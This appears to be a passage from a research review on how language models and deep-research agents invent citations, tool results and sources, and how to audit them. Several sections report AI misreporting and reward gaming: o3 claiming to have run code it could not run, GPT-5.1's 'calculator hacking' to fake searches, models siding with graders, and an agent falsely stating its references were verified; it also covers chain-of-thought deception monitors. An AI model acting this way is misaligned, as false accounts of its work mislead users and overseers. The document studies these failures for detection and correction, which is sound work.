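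Another result in the o1 cards fits the idea that training affected abstention. OpenAI tested its models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions do not contain enough information to answer, so "Unknown" is correct. GPT-4o answered 97% of these correctly, o1-preview 63% and o1 96%. Intentional hallucinations also fell sharply from o1-preview to o1. OpenAI does not say what it changed, and a comparison of two models can't show that the improvements had the same cause. But o1's score shows that a model can learn to reason at length without losing the ability to answer "Unknown".

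Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) provide more direct evidence that models learn to please their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they found that versions of o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted, against the wishes of users or developers.

### Invented actions in o3

A model can also invent the work that supposedly produced its answer. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, reports that the model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Asked for a large prime number, it gave one that was not prime and said it had checked the number with a program. When the user pointed out the mistake, the model said it had made a copying error. In other conversations, it claimed to have done calculations on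 its own laptop.

Transluce also found false claims of this kind in o1 and o3-mini, and reported that OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its GPT models. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not, or invented past experiences. The equivalent for citations is a false claim to have searched for or read a source.

Transluce's explanations for this behavior are hypotheses that it could not test by inspecting o3's training. Some apply to language models generally. A model might invent actions for the same reasons that it invents facts, or go along with a user who assumes that it can run code. Others concern the training of reasoning models. If the training rewards only correct final answers, a model may learn to guess when it can't solve a problem. A model that often had a code tool during training may continue to write as though it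 still has one. Pretending to run code might also have helped it work through some calculations.

Transluce's most distinctive hypothesis is that a model asked how it had obtained an earlier result made up a plausible account because it lacked the information to reply truthfully. OpenAI's software is documented to have dropped the chain of thought after each answer, so the model could not see it when the user asked a follow-up question. The same could happen when a user asks where a reference came from. The missing reasoning cannot explain a false claim in the first answer, because the model can still see its reasoning at that point. It also doesn't explain why the model doesn't say that it has no record.

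### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI tried to correct this behavior in GPT-5 by rewarding gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete a task. The training covered broken browsing tools, coding tasks without the necessary access, and questions about missing images.

The company then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on similar tasks. In one test, it removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. o3 gave a deceptive response, such as answering as though it could see the chart, in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The new model also did better with broken browsing tools and on impossible coding tasks. It improved less on AbstentionBench, a wider collection of questions that a model should decline, such as ones that lack essential details or have no answer. It declined 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for o3.

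Results for the next two models show that the improvement was fragile.

| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 87%* | 9%* | 34% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 87%* | 9%* | 34% | 89% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

*OpenAI reported a single figure for both formats in the GPT-5 card.

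The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from a later card, and OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, so comparing models within each pair is safer than comparing all four. The rate with broken browsing tools stayed low. With missing images, GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1, especially when the prompt contained an instruction like "Only output an integer". OpenAI concluded that the model prioritized the required format over abstaining, since it could not report a missing image with an integer.

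A request for exactly ten references in a fixed style might create the same conflict. OpenAI did not test this, but such an effect would be consistent with Davis and Mahmoud's finding that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. GPT-5.2 also gave a deceptive response in 54% of cases when the format was flexible, so the problem is not limited to strict formats.

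OpenAI designed the tests with missing inputs to provoke failure. To see how often deception occurred in ordinary use, the company ran a monitor on chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. A similar exercise with later models gave rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates cover many kinds of deception, from overconfidence to invented citations, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for citations.

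On an internal test set, an estimated 81% of the flags raised by the monitor for o3 and GPT-5 were correct, and the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations. As with o1, such figures depend on the mix of examples. If half the test set was deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest conversations, far more than the share it flagged in the representative set. The share of its flags that are correct in ordinary use is therefore uncertain.

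GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category of deception, which was omitting citations that its instructions required. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases the model had no relevant source to cite. The monitor still counted the omissions as deceptive, but a missing citation harms the reader less than an invented one. Penalizing missing citations without checking whether a suitable source exists could push a model back towards inventing them.

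### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI named this calculator hacking and attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If calling the tool earns a reward regardless of the result, a trivial sum earns as much as a careful search and takes less effort.

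In the road safety report, for example, a model could use the browsing tool to calculate 100 − 60 and then present the 40% fall in injuries as something it had looked up, without inventing a paper. A reader who checked only whether the tool had run would miss this. The trace would reveal the problem only if it included the model's input to the tool.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have discovered calculator hacking before release. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information and the final reply, and had a newer model write that reply instead. An automated audit then looked for kinds of misbehavior OpenAI was not already tracking. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking, the only significant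 new misbehavior the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

Outsiders could also have found calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 showed the behavior about as often as it did in actual use. The conversations predate GPT-5.1, so it cannot have copied the behavior from earlier replies in them.

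OpenAI has published GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking only in charts. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in its comparison of models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. That would put it above 322 per 100,000 replies, the rate of the most common such behavior in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues report that the rate of calculator hacking dropped to 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35 in GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 2,800.

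They also measured related behaviors in the same traffic:

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true when the chain of thought indicates it is not | 268 | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstating tool results or inventing them | 65 | 207 |
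| Calculator hacking | 11 | 35 |

The first row is the closest match to the intentional hallucinations in the o1 study. GPT-5.4's rate of 0.32% is near o1-preview's 0.38% and well above o1's 0.04%, but this does not show that the problem returned. The o1 figures come from synthetic prompts and a GPT-4o monitor, while the later figures come from real conversations and GPT-5 Thinking, a stronger grader that may detect more cases.

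For research tasks, the rise in misstated or invented tool results is probably the most worrying change, because it includes cases where a model attributes a made-up finding to a tool. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Some of the increase could reflect changes in how people used ChatGPT or updates to its instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes tended to come with a new model. The figures exclude business accounts, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, all of which people may use for research.

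By March 2026, OpenAI was tracking calculator hacking in its system card for GPT-5.4 as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The company judged from simulated conversations that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behavior. Using an improved simulation, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies before they looked at data from actual use. The true rate was 21 times higher, the largest error among the 20 behaviors they forecast. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software to generate replies, which they have since changed. Live web tools remain hard to simulate because their results depend on pages that keep changing.

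## Where invented sources enter a search agent's work

Access to search prevents many of the citations a model would otherwise invent from memory. *MagTrace* (2026) compares three ways for a model to report the magnetic order of materials: from memory, after a single search, and as a full research agent. For 25% of the checkable answers from memory, none of the cited titles led to a paper in the literature databases. On a measure of whether cited papers exist, are eligible for the task and support the claim, the model scored 0.43 from memory, 0.81 after one search and 0.87 as an agent. Most of the improvement came from the first search, and a source can still go wrong at any of the agent's other steps.

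Suppose a user asks a research agent whether protected bike lanes reduce cyclist injuries. The agent plans its report, searches, opens pages, takes notes, writes a draft and attaches citations, often repeating some of these steps. Depending on the system, one model may do all the work, or a lead agent called the orchestrator may assign parts of it to other agents.

### Planning and searching

An agent can plan a report around sources it has not found yet. MS-Agent, one of three open-source systems examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, writes its plan before it searches. For the cycling question, it might plan a section on controlled trials. If it finds none, it should drop the section or report that it found none, but an agent that keeps to its plan has to fill the section with something other than trials.

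*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a paper from researchers at the phone maker OPPO, describes such a case. Perplexity's deep research agent had to review 20 years of work on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using records from literature databases. It could not access the databases, but it kept its 11-chapter outline and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself.

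In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to questions that have no answer. They altered a detail, such as a date, in 25 answerable questions so that no answer fit, then gave the questions to six agents. Google's agent never correctly reported that a question had no answer. OpenAI's did so for 28% of the questions and Salesforce's for 80%. Salesforce's agent may give up easily, because it also failed to answer any of 25 solvable questions correctly. The test counted false answers, not invented sources, but an agent that puts a false answer in a report also needs a citation for it.

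### Opening pages

The agent might find the article by Moreau and Lindgren but fail to load the page. It still has the title and a short excerpt from the search results, so it can cite the article and fill in the findings from memory, which attaches an invented result to a real source. Tests by Sethi and colleagues suggest that the risk is probably greatest when the failed page load appears to have succeeded.

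Agents also cite many pages that they never try to open. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports by each of two models with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and in 45 of its reports it opened none. It worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited (2%), but its count includes only explicit requests for a full page and doesn't show how much text came with its search results.

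A source cited from an excerpt usually exists, but the excerpt may leave out the authors or the year. If the model supplies these from memory, it can get them wrong. The model may also miss a later passage that limits the result, for example to one city.

### Taking notes and drafting

Agents can lose the source of a claim when they condense what they read. A note that begins as "Moreau and Lindgren (2019) found 40% fewer injuries", with a link, might end up as "injuries down 40%". The agent that writes the draft then has a claim without a source. It can leave the claim uncited, attach another source it has, or write a reference from memory.

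*Who is the Agent to Blame?* measures such losses on 20 research tasks. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent's output and had a language model compare them with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material did not support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete. For extracted passages, they checked only whether the passage had lost essential context.

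| Sentences or passages with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages extracted from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. AI-Q, which summarizes all the results of a query together, had a far higher mistake rate than MS-Agent, which summarizes each document separately. The systems also use different models, which could explain part of the gap.

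In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The agent that writes research notes made mistakes more than twice as often, but the final report does not use everything in the notes. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. These figures come from automated labels, which exactly matched human judgments for 76% of 50 test sentences. They don't measure how often an agent replaced a lost address with an invented one.

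An agent can combine parts of several real addresses into a false one. After seeing addresses for a journal's 2018 and 2020 articles, for example, it could write one for 2019 in the same pattern. Rao and colleagues suggest that this blending may explain some of the hallucinated URLs in long reports. They could not test the idea because they had no access to the commercial agents' internal workings.

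An agent might also cite a nonexistent source by copying a fabricated reference from a real paper. Rao and colleagues report that Sakai and colleagues found hallucinated references in 0.28% of papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024, and in 2.59% in 2025. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, found that only about 0.1% of individual references were fabricated. It also notes that nobody has yet established whether later papers copy false references. Researchers could trace such copying, because a false combination of title, authors and identifier is easy to recognize when it appears again. For now, it is plausible that agents copy false references into their reports, but this is probably rare.

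### Attaching citations

Some systems write the text first and look for sources afterwards. If the draft states that injuries fell by 40%, the system has to find a page that agrees, even though it didn't get the figure from a page. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations in search-based answers were added this way. Abbas and colleagues traced a far smaller share of claims to the model's memory, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the models and the test.

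Citing while writing does not solve the problem of invented sources. In a comparison by Saxena and colleagues, human reviewers found hallucination rates of 41% when the system cited as it wrote and 37% when it added citations later.

A final check could catch many invented sources, but an agent can claim to have done one when it has not. In another of the OPPO cases, a user asked for original research papers, not reviews, on AI-assisted psychotherapy, and the agent supplied 24 references. Several of the links were inaccessible or led to nonexistent entries in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. Others led to reviews or commentaries. The agent nevertheless stated in its report that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements".

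### How early errors spread

An error in an early note can affect everything that follows. If the agent wrongly notes that Moreau and Lindgren ran a trial in Copenhagen, it may search for follow-up studies of that trial and plan a section around it. Zhan and colleagues built the DeepHalluBench benchmark to find such errors. They reconstructed the visible traces of six agents on 100 tasks, split them into individual claims and actions, and checked each one automatically.

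The first version of the paper, from January 2026, classified errors by whether they arose in planning or summarizing and whether they were explicit or implicit. The current version uses four categories, called PING after their initials:

- **Propagation:** the agent bases a later action on an earlier false claim.
- **Intent:** the agent's actions depart from the user's question, or it neglects one of the question's conditions.
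- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but does not use it.
- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that no retrieved evidence supports (fabrication), or cites a document that does not support the claim (misattribution).

Fabrication here means an unsupported claim, even one that cites a real page. None of the figures below is a rate of fabricated citations.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence (0 to 1) | Actions off the question | Neglected conditions | Actions based on earlier errors |
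|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the tasks for having produced the most errors in two other agents, and the remaining 25 were the questions with no answer. Grok has no figures for planning because its website does not show that part of its work.

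Actions based on earlier errors were rare, at no more than 1.8% for any agent. To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues also linked false claims to later ones that seemed to follow from them, and divided each trace into three equal stages. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first stage. The researchers conclude that agents need to correct errors early.

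The 57% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the error that starts a chain always comes before the others and so tends to fall early. If two errors occur at random points in a trace, the earlier one falls in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). The links between errors are also only possible dependencies, since two false claims can agree because the model holds the same mistaken belief throughout.

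Other results in the study support early checking more directly. On questions with a definite answer, most agents' wrong answers began with an unsupported claim in an intermediate summary. The agents also relied disproportionately on what they retrieved early, even when later material was better. An agent that had accepted the Copenhagen trial might therefore ignore a page that contradicted it.

### How much of the failure is fabrication

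The OPPO researchers examined both finished reports and the steps behind them. Their benchmark, FINDER, uses the same 100 research questions as Rao and colleagues' comparison of agents, but experts rewrote the questions with detailed requirements and added 419 checklist items. One task requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methods and results sections and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals.

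The researchers developed a classification of failures, called DEFT, from about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, which experts helped to refine into 14 types in three groups. Reasoning accounted for 28% of failures, retrieval for 33% and generation for 39%. The most common type, at 18.95%, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning plausible but unfounded methods, data, cases or references that make a report look rigorous. The next most common, at 16.30%, was failure to gather enough outside information. The two tended to occur together, which fits the idea that agents invent material when their searches find too little.

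The 18.95% is a share of all classified failures, not of reports or citations, and it leaves out some invented sources. The OPPO researchers use the corrosion review as their example of rigid planning, and the nonexistent PubMed Central entries as their example of failed verification. Their example of fabrication is an essay with no invented paper, in which the model Kimi K2 wrote that an investor's family fund had earned exactly 30.2% a year for two decades, although such figures are generally not public.

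Some of the coding may also be wrong. The paper includes a sample failure analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the kind that helped the other models propose categories. Gemini labelled the July 2025 archiving dates of two software plugins "entirely false future events", although July had passed when the paper appeared that December. The model apparently treated anything after its training as impossible. Human experts agreed well with a different model's coding of reports from two agents, but the published agreement scores cover only the three broad groups, not fabrication itself.

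The word "strategic" suggests intent, which a finished report can't establish. The tasks may also encourage fabrication, because some require things an agent can't do, such as interviewing experts. FINDER is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to demanding requests than of how often they invent sources in ordinary use.

### What non-resolving URLs reveal about origin

Developers of commercial agents rarely publish complete traces, so Rao and colleagues used non-resolving URLs as indirect evidence. If a model writes URLs from memory, many of those that don't resolve should have no archived copy. If it retrieves URLs from a search index, more of those that don't resolve should point to pages that have since been removed or moved but are still listed in the index.

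None of the roughly 110 non-resolving URLs from four search-augmented OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a smaller version of each) had an archived copy, compared with 65% of about 416 from OpenAI's deep research agent. Rao and colleagues take the lack of archived copies as a sign that the four models did not base those URLs on search results, and the agent's higher rate as a sign of real retrieval from a partly outdated index.

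Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the non-resolving URLs from the four OpenAI models were stale. About 15% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash with search were. At that rate, and if each URL were independent, the probability of finding no stale URLs among those from the OpenAI models would have been below one in ten million.

Memory alone does not explain a zero very well either, because a model trained on years of web text should have memorized some pages that have since disappeared. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that used its training data to write the address of a government site that had once existed but was gone. If the archive held a copy, Rao and colleagues' method would label that address stale, which would wrongly suggest that the model had retrieved it.

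Rao and colleagues could also have mistaken some stale URLs for hallucinated ones because of how they looked them up. OpenAI's search tools often add a tracking tag to the end of a link, and the researchers do not describe removing these tags. If the archive had saved a page only under its untagged URL, a search for the tagged version could miss it. Gaps in the archive would have the same effect.

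The deep research result has another possible explanation. Rao and colleagues tested links in answers that another team had collected by mid-2025, so some pages may have worked when the agent cited them and disappeared before the test. In that case, the agent could still have retrieved real pages, but the dead links would not be evidence that its index was out of date.

A complete trace would settle most of these questions by showing where each address first appeared:

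| What the trace shows | Likely origin of the non-resolving URL |
|---|---|
| A search returned the address and the page opened | Retrieved, and the page disappeared later |
| A search returned the address but the page failed to load | Retrieved from an outdated or faulty index |
| The address first appeared on another page the agent opened | Copied from that page |
| The address appeared nowhere before the agent wrote it | Written from memory, blended from other addresses or miscopied |

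For the last row, a researcher could compare the address with those the agent had already seen. If it combined the site of one with the file name of another, the model probably blended the two. If it resembled none of them, the model probably wrote it from memory.

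## Checking whether a cited source exists

Few readers have an agent's trace, but anyone can check a citation by opening its link and looking up the cited work. Researchers automate both checks to measure fabrication across thousands of citations. The automated checks pass some invented sources and reject some real ones.

### Checking a link

A program can classify a link in four steps:

1. Extract the full address from the report, without trailing punctuation or tracking tags.
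2. Request the page. A HEAD request asks the server for a status code without the page itself. If the server refuses this kind of request, send an ordinary one. A success code, usually 200, makes the link live.
3. Set aside signs of bot-blocking, such as code 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests), along with timeouts and server errors. These links are unknown until someone tries them in a real browser.
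4. If the code is 404 (not found) or 410 (gone), search the Wayback Machine to decide whether the link is stale or hallucinated.

Studies differ over which errors justify a search of the archive. In their main analysis, Rao and colleagues searched for every link that failed, including those that timed out, unless the error was a 403. Amani and colleagues searched only after a 404 or 410. Rao's team also released a checking tool, *urlhealth*. According to its page on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, the tool searches the archive only after a 404 and labels every other failure unknown.

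Most unknown links turn out to work. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of them in an automated browser, 32% showed the page and 57% showed a paywall, a robot check or a similar barrier on a working site. The other 11% were dead. Only 0.3% of the links that had returned a 403 were dead, compared with 48% of those where the connection had failed.

A link can work even when the cited source doesn't exist. Some sites return a success code with a "not found" page, so an invented address there passes the check. A link can also open a real but unrelated page. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a conference paper that cited a nonexistent 2022 journal article on "AI for language learning", with a link to a real paper about text encoding by other researchers.

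### Why the result is not a lower bound

Rao and colleagues' rates of hallucinated URLs may not be the conservative lower bounds they describe. The links they set aside must include some dead ones, as they argue, which would make the rates too low. But their main analysis also counted failed connections as non-resolving, and 52% of the failed connections in their browser test led to working sites.

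Gaps in the archive cause more error. Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies inflate the count of hallucinated URLs, but they still call the estimate a lower bound.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that 26% of 5.4 million real web addresses sampled by the Pew Research Center were dead. The archive's Wayback Machine had copies of dead pages making up 16% of the sample. Another 10% of the sample was dead and had no copy. The link check would wrongly label all of those pages, 38% of the dead ones, as hallucinated.

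The effect on a measured rate depends on how many dead pages the archive covers. Let H be the share of links labelled hallucinated, S the share labelled stale, and c the share of dead real pages that have a copy. If invented addresses never have copies, then

invented share = H − S(1 − c)/c

For OpenAI's deep research agent, H was 3.5% and S was 6.6%. With the Pew sample's coverage of 62%, dead pages without copies would account for about 4.1% of the links. That is more than H, so the agent might not have invented any addresses. For Google's agent, H was 13.3% and S was 5.2%, and the same correction leaves about 10% of the links.

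Coverage could be much higher for the pages that agents cite. The Internet Archive had copies of about 95% of the dead pages in a sample of links from 2013 *New York Times* articles, but it drew the sample from articles it had already archived, which favors high coverage. With 95% coverage, the correction would barely change either agent's rate.

Amani and colleagues' data suggest lower coverage. Of the links that ChatGPT cited from its search results, they labelled 2.0% hallucinated and 1.6% stale. If all of those pages once existed, the archive had copies of only 45% of them. Tracking tags may have hidden some copies, so coverage could be higher. Even at 45% coverage, about 7% of the links from Google's agent would still be invented. Archive gaps could therefore explain all of the links labelled hallucinated for OpenAI's agent, but only some of those for Google's.

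### Two rates for GPT-5.1

Rao and colleagues also report two different non-resolving rates for GPT-5.1 with search and do not explain the difference. The rate was 8.5% in their main analysis of ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts. It was 16.0% in a later analysis of 435 of those questions, measured before the model had access to urlhealth.

The change of rule does not seem to explain all the differences between the two analyses. The later one used urlhealth's classification, which counts fewer kinds of error as non-resolving and so should give a lower rate on the same links. The rate did fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 9.4% to 4.9%, but it rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 4.2% to 6.1%, and almost doubled for GPT-5.1.

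Reddit probably explains little of the increase. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests, and the main analysis counted them all as live. Excluding them raises the rate to 10.4%, and also excluding the links that returned a 403 (at most 17% of the total) would raise it to about 13%. The choice of questions does not seem enough to explain the increase either, since the highest rate reported for GPT-5.1 in any field was 13.8%, in classical studies.

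The two analyses may have tested different kinds of link. In the main analysis, the researchers took GPT-5.1's links from the software's record of search sources, not from the numbered citations in its answers. That record averaged 46 links per question and can include pages that the answer never cites. When GPT-5.1 later answered with the checking tool, it proposed about 11 links per question. If the 16.0% covers links that the model wrote in its answers, it includes any written from memory, whereas the main analysis's 8.5% mainly reflects whether links in the search results work.

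This is the most likely explanation, but the paper does not specify which links the 16.0% covers. Applying both rules to both sets of links would settle the question. Until then, the 8.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often GPT-5.1's citations fail.

### Checking a bibliographic reference

Many references have no link, and a link may not lead to the cited work. Checking the reference itself takes five steps:

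1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, place of publication and identifiers.
2. Look up any DOI or other identifier and compare the title it leads to with the cited title.
3. If that does not confirm the reference, search several scholarly databases for the title. Common choices are Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
4. Compare the authors and year with those of the best match.
5. Send missing or contradictory cases to a person.

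Errors in extracting references can ruin an audit. The original version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be matched to a publication. The corrected version, from November 2026, puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original audit extracted references from PDF files with software that often attached stray text to valid DOIs, which then failed to resolve. The new audit traced 731 of the 939 citations originally flagged as phantoms to the papers' source files and found that none of them were fabricated. The original software also extracted no citations from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

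A working identifier does not prove that the rest of the reference is correct. One of the survey papers cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. The audit counted it as fabricated, but a study with a different definition might call it altered.

Title searches have to allow for small differences, so most programs calculate a similarity score. A common one counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

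similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer title)

The titles "Protected Lanes and Cyclist Injury" and "Protected Lanes and Cyclist Safety" differ in five of their 34 characters, so they are 85.3% similar. They would pass the 85% threshold in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* but fail the 90% threshold that Sakai and colleagues used. To catch such near misses, the survey audit also required a close match for every substantive word in the cited title.

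Comparing author names helps, but automated comparison can miss references that mix real and invented details. In the survey audit, it flagged only two of nine such references, and the audit's author found the other seven by reading the entries. The comparison also has to tolerate initials, shortened author lists and different spellings. The year may differ legitimately when a preprint later appears in a journal.

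The person who makes the final decision needs a rule for when to call a reference fabricated. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no corresponding paper, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, sets a stricter standard, under which repeated manual searches must fail and the reference must contain verifiably false information. This rule protects authors from false accusations, but it can miss an invented reference if nobody can disprove its details.

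### What the databases miss

A failed database search is weak evidence of fabrication. In the survey audit, 326 references went to manual review, and only 13 (4%) were fabricated. Another 226 were real works, including 18 with damaged entries and 19 that were missing from the databases. A further 79 were grey literature, which is material published outside journals and academic presses, such as theses, technical reports and blog posts.

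Different sources need different searches. Many books have an ISBN but no DOI, so a checker should search library catalogs for them. A chapter should be looked up under the title of the whole book. For grey literature, a checker should try the issuing organization's website first, then a web archive. Databases may list works in other languages only under their original titles, and the authors' names may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A checker should search for the original title and use national databases where they exist.

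Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five citation-checking tools on documents with hallucinated citations. One was *CheckIfExist* (2026), which searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn. The tools often gave useful warnings but suffered from extraction errors, incomplete records, limited coverage and inconsistent results. An audit should therefore report "not found" and "could not be checked" separately from "fabricated".

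Databases can also list invented works. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a nonexistent 2024 conference paper attributed to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. At least two real papers cite it. Google Scholar creates some entries from other papers' bibliographies, so one invented reference can produce an entry. A checker should look for the work itself or a publisher's record of it.

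### How accurate the checkers are

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how often checkers are wrong on 6,475 correct references and 2,967 faulty ones. They made 2,500 of the faulty references by altering real ones, giving 1,000 a false title, 1,000 false authors and 500 other errors, such as a wrong year or DOI. They took the other 467 from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. Many of the faulty references are altered rather than fabricated, so the test measures how well a checker detects any serious error.

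The researchers compared several language models and the commercial detector GPTZero with their own system, which runs web and scholarly searches and uses a language model to assess the results. The percentages below, of references caught and references wrongly flagged, are calculated from their published counts.

| Checker | Faulty references caught, generated / real-world | Correct references wrongly flagged, generated / real-world | Accuracy, generated / real-world |
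|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% / 95% | 4% / 5% | 96.6% / 94.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 78% | 0% / 48% | 96.5% / 55.9% |
| GPTZero | 72% / 72% | 17% / 47% | 78.4% / 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% / 75% | 14% / 14% | 81.4% / 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 75% | 94% / 26% | 44.3% / 74.0% |

The system's accuracy fell only slightly on real-world cases. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, which reported a larger drop, from 97% to 90%. GPT-5.2 did much worse, mainly because it rejected almost half of the correct references from real sources. It had accepted every correct reference in the generated set. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to.

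GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in the generated set as in the set from real sources, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their generated errors resemble real ones. But it wrongly flagged almost three times as large a share of correct references in the set from real sources as it did in the generated set. The correct references from real sources are messier than the clean database entries in the generated set. A benchmark with realistic errors can therefore still overstate a checker's accuracy if its correct references are cleaner than those found in practice.

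The share of flags that were right also fell for CiteAudit's own system, from 95% on the generated set to 75% on the real-world set. Most of this drop would have occurred even if the system's error rates had stayed the same, because 41% of references in the generated set were faulty, compared with only 14% in the real-world set. Faulty references are rarer still in most published papers. If 1% of references were faulty, only about 16% of the system's flags would be right.

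### Correcting for checker error

A known error rate makes it possible to correct the total, even though it cannot show which flags are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of real references that it passes. If the true fabrication rate is p, the flagged share is

flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

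p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a checker with 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of references, the true fabrication rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.92, or about 3.3%. Among 1,000 references, about 33 would be fabricated, and the checker would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 967 real ones, so 60% of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

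The estimated rate depends heavily on the checker's specificity. It would be 4.3% at a specificity of 96% and 2.2% at 94%. At 92%, false alarms could account for every flag. Specificity measured on one collection may not apply to another, especially one with more books or more references in other languages. The safest approach is to check a random sample of the references under study by hand, including some that the checker passed.

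### An audit of 111 million references

Fabricated citations are so rare across the scientific literature that even a 1% false-alarm rate could hide them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this by measuring how often their method failed to find references in papers from before language models were widely used. They examined about 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central.

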